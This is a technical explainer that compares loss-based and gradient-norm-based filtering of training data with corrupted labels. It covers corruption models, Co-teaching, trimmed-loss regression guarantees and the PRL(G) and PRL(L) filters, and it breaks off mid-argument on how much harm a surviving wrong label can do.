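# Filtering training data by loss or by gradient norm when labels are corrupted

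## Corrupted labels and the scores used to filter them

Supervised machine learning fits a model to training examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label that gives the right answer for it. Label corruption replaces some of these labels with wrong ones and leaves the inputs unchanged. The corruption rate, written ε, is the share of examples with a wrong label. A large neural network can fit the wrong labels along with the right ones, and doing so lowers its accuracy on new data. A common remedy is filtering, in which the learner scores every example, drops the worst-scoring share and trains on the rest. The two usual scores are the example's loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the label, and the norm (the length) of the example's gradient, which measures how strongly the example affects the model's parameters in a training step.

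Wrong labels are common. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 5% for real-world datasets. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with error rates of 9.0%, 17.2% and 40.2%. In a set of food photographs from the web, each labeled with its search query, 18.4% of the labels were wrong.

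### Loss, gradient and the training step

A classifier for $K$ classes turns an input into $K$ numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The label is a vector $y$ with a 1 at the labelled class and 0 everywhere else. If $c$ is the labelled class and $p_c$ is the probability the model assigns to it, the example's cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_c$. The loss is zero when $p_c = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_c$ approaches zero. A model that has learned what cats look like assigns "dog" a low probability for a picture of a cat, so the wrong label "dog" produces a large loss. In regression, where the model predicts quantities, the usual loss is the squared loss $\tfrac12\|\hat y - y\|^2$, where $\hat y$ is the prediction and $y$ is the target.

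Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters $\theta$. The gradient $g_i$ of example $i$ is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which that example's loss rises fastest, and its length is the rate of the rise. Each example therefore pulls the parameters along $-g_i$, and a training step follows the average pull of a small random batch of $m$ examples:

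$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. An average has no protection against a single huge entry. In a batch of 100, one example with a gradient a hundred times the usual length can outweigh all the others together.

### Kinds of label corruption

The damage depends on how the wrong labels arise as well as on how many there are. For example, a dataset of cat, dog and horse photographs might have 20% of its labels corrupted.

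Under random corruption, also called symmetric, each wrong label is drawn uniformly from the other classes, regardless of what the photograph shows. Of 100 cat photographs, 80 keep their label, about 10 are relabeled as dogs and about 10 as horses. Some experimenters draw from all the classes, including the true one, so some redrawn labels are correct. For this case, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give a real rate of about $\rho(N-1)/N$ for a nominal rate $\rho$ and $N$ classes. So "40% noise" on ten classes may mean that about 36% of the labels are wrong.

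Random errors are fairly benign because they follow no common pattern. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that, with two classes, random flips preserve the expected ordering of candidate classifiers. If a classifier has true error $R$ and each label flips with probability $\eta_f < \tfrac12$, the classifier disagrees with the noisy labels at an expected rate of $\eta_f + (1-2\eta_f)R$. At a flip rate of 20%, classifiers with true errors of 5% and 10% have expected disagreement rates of 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks but the better classifier still has the lower rate.

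In pair-flip corruption, all the wrong labels in a class name the same other class. For example, 20 of the 100 cats are labelled as dogs, while mislabelled dogs become horses and mislabelled horses become cats. This imitates systematic confusions. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the example of an annotator who mistakes a truck for an automobile in a blurry picture. When errors are concentrated on one wrong label, that label becomes nearly as common as the true one at a much lower corruption rate than when errors are scattered. *SIGUA* (2018) shows this with five classes. With 45% pair-flip corruption, the true label leads the wrong one by 10 points (55% to 45%), whereas with 50% symmetric corruption it leads each wrong label by 37.5 points (50% to 12.5%).

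Instance-dependent corruption varies with the individual input. *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows an image of an airplane against open sea, mislabeled "ship". *CleaR* (2024) creates such errors by training a classifier on the original data and relabeling examples with the classifier's second choice. An example is more likely to be relabeled when the classifier's scores for its top two classes are closer.

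In adversarial corruption, an attacker chooses incorrect labels to do the most harm, possibly with knowledge of the data and the learning algorithm. An attacker who expects a loss filter can choose incorrect labels whose losses are indistinguishable from those of clean ones, and *BadLabel* (2023) constructs such labels. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) tests a different attack, which flips the labels of the examples with the largest gradients. In some models in learning theory, the adversary can also alter the inputs, which is a harder problem than label corruption.

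Under agnostic corruption, the learner assumes nothing about the corruption except its rate. Suppose a buyer of 10,000 labels knows only that at most 1,000 are wrong. The cause may be scattered slips, one confused annotator or a saboteur, and a guarantee for the agnostic case has to cover all of them. *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem as a game in which an adversary with full knowledge of the data and the algorithm may change up to a fraction ε of the labels to any valid values, and the learner must then do well on the clean data. Experiments can test only particular corruptions, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so establishing agnostic robustness requires a proof.

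### The loop that both filters share

Loss filters, which go back to a method known as self-paced learning, and gradient filters differ only in the score. The procedure around it is the same:

1. Draw a random batch from the training set.
2. Compute every example's score under the current model.
3. Rank the batch and drop the top share τ.
4. Average the gradients of the remaining examples and take one training step.
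5. Go back to step 1 with the updated model.

An example that the filter drops at step 3 stays in the training set. It may come up again a little later and pass, because its score changes as the model changes. The filter and the model therefore affect each other. Once the model begins to fit a wrong label, the example's score improves, the filter lets it through, and the model fits the label further.

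If the learner knows the corruption rate ε, the natural setting for the share τ is ε, though the number of wrong labels still varies from batch to batch. At a corruption rate of 20%, a batch of 128 holds about 26 wrong labels on average, but 21 or 30 would not be unusual. If ε is unknown, the learner has to tune τ, which is hard without clean data. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, studied a one-off version of the loop, in which a trained model scores the whole dataset once and a fresh model trains on the examples that remain. When they tuned the cut on validation data that also contained wrong labels, they usually ended up dropping nothing.

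### Three scores for one example

"Gradient norm" is an ambiguous term, and there are really three scores to keep apart. A small model shows the difference. It takes two measurements of a photograph, $x = (1, 2)$, and computes its logits for cat, dog and horse by multiplying them with a table of six weights:

$$z = Wx, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = (2, 1, 0).$$

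The softmax probabilities are $p = (0.665,\ 0.245,\ 0.090)$. The photograph shows a cat but is labeled "dog", so $y = (0, 1, 0)$.

The loss is $-\log 0.245 = 1.41$.

The loss-layer gradient norm is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's outputs, here the logits. For cross-entropy, that gradient is $p - y$, the predicted probabilities minus the label. In the example, the gradient is $(0.665,\ -0.755,\ 0.090)$, with length 1.01.

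The full gradient norm is the length of the gradient with respect to all the parameters, here the six weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight that links measurement $j$ to class $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,x_j$. The six values are 0.67 and 1.33 for cat, −0.76 and −1.51 for dog, and 0.09 and 0.18 for horse. The full gradient norm is therefore 2.26, which equals the loss-layer norm times the length of the input, $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$.

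The same photograph under each of the three possible labels gives:

| Score | "cat" (right) | "dog" (wrong) | "horse" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.41 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Loss-layer gradient norm | 0.42 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Full gradient norm | 0.95 | 2.26 | 2.58 |

All three scores are lowest for the correct label, so any of them can serve as a filter, but they increase by different amounts. Changing the label from "dog" to "horse" raises the loss by a full unit and the loss-layer norm by only 0.14. For cross-entropy, the loss-layer norm is at most $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, while the loss is unbounded.

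The full norm also depends on something that the other two scores leave out. Give the model a third measurement with the value 4, and set all its weights to zero for now. The logits stay the same, and so do the loss and the loss-layer norm, but under the label "dog" the full norm jumps from 2.26 to 4.63, because the gradient now has entries for the three new weights. In a deep network the counterpart of the input's length is the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs by the parameters, which measures the example's sensitivity. The full gradient is

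$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = J^{\top}(p - y).$$

The label enters the gradient only through the loss-layer gradient, $p - y$, so with the model held fixed, a wrong label changes that term but not the Jacobian. Liu and colleagues build on this fact with two gradient filters. PRL(G) ranks examples by full gradient norm, and PRL(L) ranks them by loss-layer gradient norm.

The two norms have other names in research on which examples a training set can do without. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, average each norm over several training runs, and call the averaged full norm GraNd and the averaged loss-layer norm EL2N. They found that EL2N approximates GraNd well after a few passes through the data. Their argument for the approximation assumes that the gradients of the different logits are roughly perpendicular and of similar size across examples, so it doesn't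 justify treating the two as the same quantity.

Paul and colleagues also use the scores in the opposite way from a filter, keeping high-scoring examples as informative and discarding low-scoring ones. This fails badly when labels are corrupted. With 10% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong at random, Horváth and colleagues kept the quarter of the data with the highest EL2N and reached a test accuracy of 27.5%, against 81.8% for a random quarter.

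### Finding wrong labels and limiting their harm

A filter can aim to detect wrong labels or to limit the damage they do. Detection is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label scores higher than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 for guesswork, 1 for a perfect ranking). Limiting damage means ending up with a model close to the one that clean data would have produced, regardless of which wrong labels get through the filter. Liu and colleagues aim to limit damage by keeping the average gradient of the remaining examples near the clean average, so they accept a wrong label in the batch if it has little effect on that average.

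A filter can miss most of the wrong labels and still remove most of their effect on the average gradient. Suppose a model has one parameter and a batch has ten examples, three of them with wrong labels. The gradients of those three have the same sign and magnitudes of 9, 0.5 and 0.5. Each filter may drop two examples. Filter A drops the two wrong labels with small gradients, and the one it misses shifts the average gradient of the remaining eight examples by 9/8, or about 1.1. Filter B drops the wrong label with the large gradient and, by mistake, a clean example. It misses two of the three wrong labels, but together they shift the average by only 1/8, or about 0.13.

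Paul and colleagues prove a bound on how much removing one example from a training step can change the rate at which the loss on any other example falls. The bound is a constant times the removed example's full gradient norm. Removing an example with a small gradient therefore has a small effect, but removing one with a large gradient may also have a small effect, because large gradients can cancel. The bound covers only a single step, and training takes many thousands.

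An experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows how much that last restriction matters. They sorted 20,000 instance-dependent wrong labels in CIFAR-10 by how early a first network had learned them, then split them into five groups of 4,000. They added each group in turn to the same 30,000 clean examples and trained new networks. All five training sets had the same corruption rate, about 12%, but the networks trained on the earliest-learned errors did markedly worse on test data. These errors, like the airplane over the sea, have plausible wrong labels. Once a network has learned such a label, the example's loss is low and $p - y$ is short, so filtering by either the loss or the loss-layer norm will tend to keep it. A small gradient at the time of scoring is therefore imperfect evidence that a label is harmless over the whole of training.

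Studies disagree about how closely a filter's ability to detect wrong labels tracks the performance of the model trained on the filtered data. George and colleagues compared many detectors on text and tabular data and found only a "mild correlation" between the two. This may be partly because filters also discard clean examples. Most detectors remove a larger share of the rarer classes, whose examples are hard to predict and hard to replace. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), however, reports that the algorithms with better detection also led to better final accuracy. These findings are compatible. A perfect detector removes every wrong label and a useless one removes few, so some link is bound to appear across a wide enough range of detection quality. When two filters detect wrong labels about equally well, the outcome can still depend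 on which ones each filter misses.

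## Filtering by small loss

Dropping the observations that fit worst is as old as the method of least squares. When Adrien-Marie Legendre wrote about the method in 1805, he advised rejecting any equation whose error looked too large and solving again with the rest. *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (Bhatia, Jain and Kar, 2015) quotes the passage. Modern loss filters use the same approach, and they need little compute because calculating a loss takes one forward pass per example and no gradient.

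### Four ways to select by loss

Self-paced learning originally had nothing to do with wrong labels. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, wanted to keep training from getting stuck in poor solutions, and proposed starting with easy examples and adding harder ones later. They give each example a switch $v_i$, which is 1 if the example takes part and 0 if not, and choose the switches and the parameters together. Leaving out a regularisation term, the objective is

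$$\min_{\theta,\,v}\ \sum_i v_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\;-\;\lambda\sum_i v_i .$$

With the parameters held fixed, switching example $i$ on changes the total by $\ell_i-\lambda$, so the best choice is to keep exactly the examples with a loss below $\lambda$. The learner then retrains on those examples, updates the switches, and repeats. In the experiments, the first $\lambda$ included more than half of the examples, and each round multiplied it by 1.3 until all of them were included. With corrupted data, this schedule ends by training on every wrong label, so a filter has to stop it early.

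Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, do so by fixing the share α of examples to keep. Their target is the trimmed loss, the smallest total loss that any model can reach on any subset of that size:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor}\ \sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(\theta).$$

Finding the exact minimum is intractable in general, even for linear regression, so they alternate between the two choices:

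1. Train a model on all the data (this step is optional).
2. Compute the loss of every example and keep the share α with the smallest.
3. Train on the kept examples, either from the current parameters or from fresh random ones.
4. Return to step 2.

Step 2 finds the subset with the lowest loss under the current model, and step 3 looks for the model with the lowest loss on that subset. The trimmed loss therefore never rises as long as step 3 finds a model that fits the subset at least as well as the current one. The procedure can still settle on a bad model and subset if each is the best match for the other. When the model is a neural network, reinitializing its parameters in step 3 gives some protection, because it erases what the old parameters had learned from wrong labels.

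Shah, Wu and Sanghavi (2020), in *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust*, build the selection into the single training step. Their min-k loss SGD draws $k$ examples at random, computes their losses, and takes a gradient step on the one with the smallest loss. With $k=1$ this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. If the $n$ training examples stand in order of loss, smallest first, the probability that a step uses the $i$-th is

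$$P_i=\frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\quad\text{or}\quad P_i=\frac{(n-i+1)^k-(n-i)^k}{n^k},$$

for draws without and with replacement. In the first case the $i$-th example wins only if the other $k-1$ draws all come from the $n-i$ examples ranked below it. In the second, all $k$ draws must land at rank $i$ or worse, but not all at rank $i+1$ or worse. With 100 examples and two draws with replacement, the best example has a 1.99% chance per step and the worst 0.01%, where ordinary training gives each of them 1%.

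Summing the second formula over a group of examples gives the probability that a step uses one of them. If the wrong labels make up a share ε of the data and have the largest losses, a step uses one only when all $k$ draws come from that group, which has probability $\varepsilon^k$. At a corruption rate of 20%, that is 4% for two draws and 0.8% for three. If the wrong labels have the smallest losses instead, the probability is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, or 36% and 49%. Selection by loss amplifies whatever ranking the current model produces, so the starting point matters a lot. Shah and colleagues study a simpler model of outliers rather than adversarial corruption.

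The feedback between filter and model is the motive for Co-teaching, by Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*. To weaken it, Han and colleagues train two networks with different random starting parameters:

1. Draw a batch and compute every example's loss under both networks.
2. Let each network pick the share $R$ of the batch with the smallest losses.
3. Train the first network on the second one's picks, and the second on the first one's.
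4. After each pass through the data, lower $R$.

The share of each batch kept after $t$ passes is $R(t)=1-\varepsilon\cdot\min(t/10,\,1)$. At a corruption rate of 45%, the networks keep 95.5% of each batch after the first pass and 55% from the tenth onwards. The exchange is meant to help because the two networks make different mistakes. If the first has begun to fit a wrong label and passes that example on, the second may still have a high loss on it and so not select it for the first. Han and colleagues support this argument with an analogy to students checking each other's exam papers rather than a proof, but their experiments are consistent with it. On handwritten digits with 45% pair-flip corruption, Co-teaching reached a test accuracy of 87.6%, against 80.9% for a comparable single-network method, in which the network's errors feed back into itself, and 56.5% for ordinary training. With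 20% symmetric corruption, the advantage over the single-network method shrank to about half a percentage point.

### Why clean labels have smaller losses early in training

All four methods depend on mislabeled examples having larger losses than correctly labeled ones when examples are selected. Shen and Sanghavi trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, once with random errors and once with systematic errors, and tracked its accuracy on the clean and mislabeled training examples. In both cases the network was more accurate on the clean examples during the early passes.

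A small calculation shows why. Take the 100 cat photographs from the example of random corruption, of which 80 have the label "cat", 10 "dog" and 10 "horse". Early in training the network has learned only coarse features and can't tell one cat from another, so it gives all 100 the same probabilities, say a third for each class. The average loss-layer gradient over the group is the prediction minus the average label:

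$$\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)-(0.8,\,0.1,\,0.1)=(-0.47,\ 0.23,\ 0.23).$$

Training moves against the gradient, and because the 80 right labels outnumber the 20 wrong ones, it raises the cat logit for the whole group, including the photographs labeled "dog" and "horse". While the network gives every photograph in the group the same prediction, the best it can do is match the label frequencies, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At that prediction, the loss on a right label has fallen from 1.10 to 0.22, and the loss on a wrong one has risen from 1.10 to 2.30. Later the network learns details that distinguish individual photographs, and it can start to fit the wrong labels one by one. Co-teaching's ten-pass schedule is meant to reach the full drop rate before that happens.

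### When the majority is too thin

A loss filter can throw out the clean examples first if the most common label in a group is wrong. Suppose 60% of the cats are labeled "dog". The best prediction for the group is then 0.4 for cat and 0.6 for dog, so the loss is 0.92 on the right label and 0.51 on the wrong one.

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, turn this into a general condition. They describe the corruption by a noise matrix $T$, in which $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the label $j$. The matrix must be diagonally dominant, which means that each diagonal entry exceeds every other entry in its row and in its column:

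$$T_{ii}>\max\Big\{\max_{j\neq i}T_{ij},\ \max_{j\neq i}T_{ji}\Big\}\quad\text{for every class } i.$$

They prove that, under this condition, the network that minimises the expected cross-entropy on the noisy data gives a correctly labeled example a smaller loss than any wrongly labeled example *with the same label*. This network predicts row $i$ of the matrix for every example of class $i$, so its top prediction is right only if the diagonal entry is the largest in its row. Among the examples labeled "dog", the real dogs have a loss of $-\log T_{\text{dog},\text{dog}}$ and the mislabeled cats have a loss of $-\log T_{\text{cat},\text{dog}}$, so the real dogs have the smallest loss only if the diagonal entry is the largest in its column.

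A real network only approximates the ideal one. Gui and colleagues show that it still ranks two such examples correctly if every predicted probability is off by less than half the gap between the two matrix entries. For the cats with 20% random corruption, the gap is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so errors must stay below 0.35. For 45% pair-flip corruption, it is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so errors must stay below 0.05. Consistent with this, 90.8% of the examples they selected had correct labels when they trained on a quarter of a noisy CIFAR-10 set, and 95.5% did when they trained on the full set, which brings the network closer to the ideal.

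They also plotted the losses of correct and incorrect CIFAR-10 examples at several levels of corruption. With pair-flip corruption of 50% and 60%, the matrix is no longer diagonally dominant, and incorrect examples could have smaller losses than correct ones. The same happened at those rates when they flipped labels only between similar classes, such as truck to automobile. No method of using the losses can fully fix this, because when most cats are labeled "dog", the labels alone can't show that "cat" is the right answer.

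The theorem applies only to examples with the same label, but the filters described so far rank all examples together. This can place mislabeled examples ahead of correctly labeled ones even when the theorem's condition holds. Suppose 40% of cats keep their label and the rest are split evenly among dog, truck and automobile, while 45% of trucks are labeled "automobile" and all other labels are right. The ideal network then has a loss of 0.92 on a correctly labeled cat and 0.80 on a mislabeled truck. Gui and colleagues therefore rank each label's examples separately. They also average each example's loss over the whole of training, because the loss fluctuates from one pass to the next. The table gives the percentage of selected CIFAR-10 examples that have correct labels when each method keeps a fraction of the data equal to the fraction with correct labels.

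| Corruption | Labels actually wrong | Co-teaching | Averaged loss | Averaged loss, ranked per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, nominal 70% | 63% | 85.3 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| Random, nominal 90% | 81% | 32.7 | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| Pair-flip, 40% | 40% | 81.4 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Similar classes, 40% in five of ten | 20% | 90.6 | 92.0 | 95.0 |

Ranking per label helps only in the last row, the one case where corruption rates differ between classes. Co-teaching selects better with 63% of the labels wrong at random than with 40% wrong by pair-flip, so the corruption rate alone is a poor guide to how hard the filtering is. Diagonal dominance is not enough in practice. The matrix in the second row meets the condition, with 0.19 on the diagonal against 0.09 elsewhere, but the margin for error is only 0.05, and two thirds of the examples Co-teaching selects are mislabeled.

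### Guarantees against an adversary

Gui and colleagues assume that wrong labels depend only on the true class, but an adversary can violate this assumption. Liu and colleagues object that filters such as Co-teaching lack theoretical guarantees of robustness. They say that the existing guarantees against agnostic corruption for linear models do not carry over directly to deep networks, but they mention these results only briefly and understate their strength.

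Bhatia and colleagues assume that each response is a linear function of the input plus a corruption, $y_i=\langle w^*,x_i\rangle+b_i$, where $b_i$ is zero for all but a share ε of the examples. The adversary sees all the inputs and the true parameters $w^*$ before choosing which responses to change and by how much, but can't change the inputs. The algorithm applies Legendre's advice repeatedly. Each round fits least squares to an active set, computes the error on every example, and makes the share $1-\beta$ with the smallest errors the next active set. The dropped share β must be at least ε. Statisticians call this all-or-nothing cut hard thresholding.

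The proof rests on two facts. After a least-squares fit, the error in the parameters comes entirely from the corruptions still in the active set, because the clean examples agree perfectly with $w^*$. And a corruption stays in the active set only if its error is small compared with the errors on clean examples, which themselves come from the previous round's surviving corruptions. So each round's survivors limit the size of the next round's. Writing $\|b_t\|$ for the length of the vector of corruptions still active in round $t$, Bhatia and colleagues obtain

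$$\|b_{t+1}\|\le(1+\sqrt2)\,\frac{\Lambda_\beta}{\lambda_{1-\beta}}\,\|b_t\|.$$

Here $\Lambda_\beta$ is the largest eigenvalue over all subsets containing a share $\beta$ of the inputs, and $\lambda_{1-\beta}$ is the smallest over all subsets containing a share $1-\beta$. They measure the most and the least influence that such subsets can have on the fit in any direction. If the factor in front is below 1, the surviving corruption shrinks geometrically and the algorithm recovers $w^*$ exactly. The condition fails when a few unusual inputs dominate the fit, since an adversary would corrupt those inputs.

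For inputs from a Gaussian distribution, and with enough examples, the proof works for β below 1/65, or about 1.5%. No algorithm can tolerate 50% corruption, because the adversary could then make half of the responses fit some other parameters perfectly, and nothing would distinguish the two halves. In experiments the method tolerated about 40%, but those experiments added random errors to randomly chosen responses. Larger errors made recovery easier because they stood out more, so an adversary does better with moderate ones.

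Real responses also contain measurement noise, with standard deviation σ, and the early guarantees are weak when this noise is present. Bhatia and colleagues bound the final error by a constant times σ, no matter how small the corruption rate is. Shen and Sanghavi give a bound of the same order for their trimmed-loss procedure. If the clean share of the data is above a certain threshold and the learner keeps less than the clean share, the error at least halves in every round until it reaches a floor set by the noise, and more data does not remove this floor.

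Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, lowered the bound to order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Constants aside, that is about 0.05σ at a corruption rate of 1%. No method can beat order $\sigma\varepsilon$, so this simple filter is close to the best possible. The error is also of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for binomial regression, which for a single trial is a two-class linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. These results require inputs without heavy tails and a corruption rate below a small, unspecified constant. They also require a number of examples on the order of the number of parameters divided by $\varepsilon^2$, which is around a million for 100 parameters and 1% corruption.

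The amount of corruption a filter can tolerate depends heavily on what the adversary knows. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) studies an adversary who picks the corruptions without seeing the data. The paper's filter adjusts its threshold as it runs, and its estimates converge to the true parameters as the amount of data grows, even if the corrupted share approaches 100%.

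Loss filtering has a good worst-case theory for linear models, but Liu and colleagues are right that the theory doesn't extend to deep networks. The proofs assume that the adversary can't influence the inputs, but a deep network learns its own features from the corrupted labels, so the adversary can influence them. Shen and Sanghavi point out that their analysis would apply to a network's last layer if the earlier layers stayed fixed.

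### Failures without an adversary

In medical imaging, practitioners often freeze a large pretrained vision model and train a small classifier on its features. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, tested loss filtering in this setting on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. They froze the vision model DINOv2, trained a two-layer network on its features with some labels known to be wrong, and measured how much the loss distributions of clean and wrong labels overlapped (0% for full separation, 100% for identical distributions). The overlap was 53.2% with 20% symmetric corruption, 60.7% with 40% symmetric corruption, and 61.0% with 40% corruption that swapped similar diagnoses.

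They give two reasons for the overlap. A small classifier on fixed features has little freedom, so its losses are close together. Similar diagnoses also have similar features, so a lesion labeled with either of two similar diagnoses gets a middling loss, whether or not the label is correct. For networks that also adapt the vision model, they cite overlaps of 20 to 30%, but they did not measure that case themselves.

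Li and Wang's figures do not support their conclusion that the small-loss criterion "fundamentally fails" here. With a 53% overlap between the losses of clean and wrong labels, the best rule based on loss alone would misjudge about 27% of examples if the two kinds were equally common. Under 40% symmetric corruption, 95.2% of the labels were right among the 39% of examples with the smallest losses. Their preferred alternative, which keeps an example if the model's prediction agrees with its label, reached 82.2%. With swapped diagnoses, selecting by loss was still more accurate, at 82.2% against 79.2%. The ranking is less reliable at higher losses. When about 60% of the examples were kept, as a filter matched to the corruption rate would do, nearly a third of the kept labels were wrong.

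Co-teaching did much worse than expected from these overlaps. With 40% of labels swapped between similar diagnoses, its overall accuracy was 68.1%, but it recognised no cases in three of the eight classes, including squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Its average accuracy per class was 35.1%, compared with 53.6% for training without a filter. The largest class in this dataset is 54 times the size of the smallest. Examples of rare classes already have high losses, and the swaps raised them further, so a filter that ranks all labels together removed whole classes from training. On a more balanced set of blood-cell images, with the same kind and rate of corruption, Co-teaching scored 94.1%, compared with 82.3% without a filter.

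Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* that a large loss can mean either that the label is wrong or that the example belongs to a rare group and the filter has not yet let the network train on it. They average each example's losses over time and subtract a bonus from that average if the filter has seldom selected the example. The lower score lets the network train on such an example, and if its loss then falls readily, it was probably clean.

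Photographs that carry several labels at once pose another problem. In *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough*, Chelouche, Lachaize and colleagues (2024) adapted Co-teaching to aerial images labeled for the presence or absence of 17 features, such as buildings or trees. About a fifth of the labels are "present". They flipped 20% of all labels in two ways and scored the models by mean average precision, where 100 is perfect.

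| Training | Marks inverted uniformly | Equal numbers added and removed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49.0 | 40.1 |
| Co-teaching | 72.8 | 41.9 |
| Perfect removal of wrong marks | 79.9 | 78.5 |

Perfect removal works in both cases, so the problem is the ranking. The condition of Gui and colleagues explains the difference. Under uniform inversion, a feature that is present keeps its "present" mark 80% of the time. To add and remove marks in equal numbers at the same overall rate, the experimenters had to delete half of all the true "present" marks. A present feature is then equally likely to be marked "present" or "absent", so the diagonal entry is no longer larger than the other entry in its row. Under plain cross-entropy, the ideal network therefore has the same loss on a correct "present" as on a wrong "absent". Discarding more did not help. Without a filter, 80% of the marks are correct,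 and just under 85% of the marks Co-teaching kept were correct, however many it discarded.

Chelouche and colleagues then used 249,093 images from real sewer inspections, where inspectors disagree and the camera misses part of the pipe. Co-teaching scored 55.7 and ordinary training 56.0. The filter brought no benefit, though the gap is too small to show that it did harm. They take this as a sign that real inspection errors resemble the second kind of corruption more than the first.

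## Filtering by large gradient norm

No theorem guarantees that a loss filter's ranking in a deep network stays reliable against an adversary, so Liu and colleagues aim only to keep each batch's average gradient close to what it would be with clean labels, even if some wrong labels get through. To justify this aim, they have to prove that a small error in every gradient does limited harm over a whole training run, and that filtering by gradient norm keeps the error small.

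### From a gradient error to a trained model

Let $\varphi(\theta)$ be the average loss on the clean data, which the learner never sees. At each step the learner follows a direction $\nabla\varphi(\theta)+b+\xi$. The noise $\xi$ comes from drawing a random batch and averages out over time. The bias $b$ comes from the wrong labels and from the filter's own mistakes, and it does not average out. Liu and colleagues assume that the bias is never longer than $\zeta$, that the noise has variance at most $\sigma^2$, and that the gradient of $\varphi$ changes at a rate of at most $M$ as the parameters move. A standard argument then limits the expected effect of one step, for any learning rate $\eta\le 1/M$:

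$$\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(\theta_{t+1})-\varphi(\theta_t)\ \le\ -\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\varphi(\theta_t)\|^2+\frac{\eta}{2}\zeta^2+\frac{\eta^2M}{2}\sigma^2 .$$

Noise aside, a step lowers the clean loss as long as the clean gradient is longer than $\zeta$. Once it is shorter, the bias can cancel it. Adding up $N$ steps shows that the smallest expected squared gradient norm along the way is at most

$$\frac{2F}{\eta N}+\zeta^2+\eta M\sigma^2,$$

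where $F$ is the gap between the initial clean loss and its lowest possible value. More steps and a smaller learning rate shrink the first and last terms, but $\zeta^2$ remains. A model with one parameter and clean loss $\theta^2/2$ shows that this can't be improved in general. With a constant bias of $\zeta$, training comes to rest at $\theta=-\zeta$, where the clean gradient has a length of exactly $\zeta$.

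The theorem is about the best step of the run, and the learner can't identify that step without clean data. A small clean gradient also means only that the clean loss is nearly flat at that point. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a small clean gradient leads to good accuracy on new data.

### PRL(G) and PRL(L)

Both filters follow the loop from the first section, but they compute gradients at different points. PRL(G) computes the full gradient of each example in the batch separately, drops the fraction ε with the largest gradient norms, and averages the rest. PRL(L) first computes only the predictions $\hat y$ and uses them to calculate each example's loss-layer norm $\|\hat y-y\|$. It then drops the fraction τ with the largest values and computes the average gradient of the remaining examples in one ordinary backward pass.

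In practice, PRL(L) raises τ gradually over the first few passes through the data, as Co-teaching does. For regression with the squared loss, the loss is half the square of $\|\hat y-y\|$, so PRL(L) drops the same examples as a loss filter would.

PRL(G) takes much longer to run than PRL(L). Liu and colleagues timed one pass through CIFAR-10 at 37.0 seconds for standard training, 54.8 seconds for PRL(L) and 145.6 seconds for PRL(G). PRL(G) needs a separate full-length gradient for each example, which they computed for the timing with the software library Opacus. Standard training doesn't need separate gradients, because the backward pass produces their sum directly.

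PRL(G) is also incompatible with batch normalization, a common layer in image networks that rescales each internal feature by its mean and variance over the batch. Each example's loss then depends on every input in the batch, so no gradient can be attributed to that example alone. Liu and colleagues therefore had to leave PRL(G) out of their main classification tests. For the timings, they replaced batch normalization with group normalization, which computes its statistics within each example.

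### How much harm a surviving wrong label can do

Suppose a batch of $m$ examples contains $\varepsilon m$ mislabeled examples and the filter drops $\varepsilon m$ examples. If a mislabeled example remains, the filter must have dropped a clean example with at least as large a norm. Let $k$ be the largest loss-layer gradient norm among all clean examples, and $v$ the largest among the mislabeled examples that remain. Under PRL(L), $v$ is at most $k$, whatever the adversary does.

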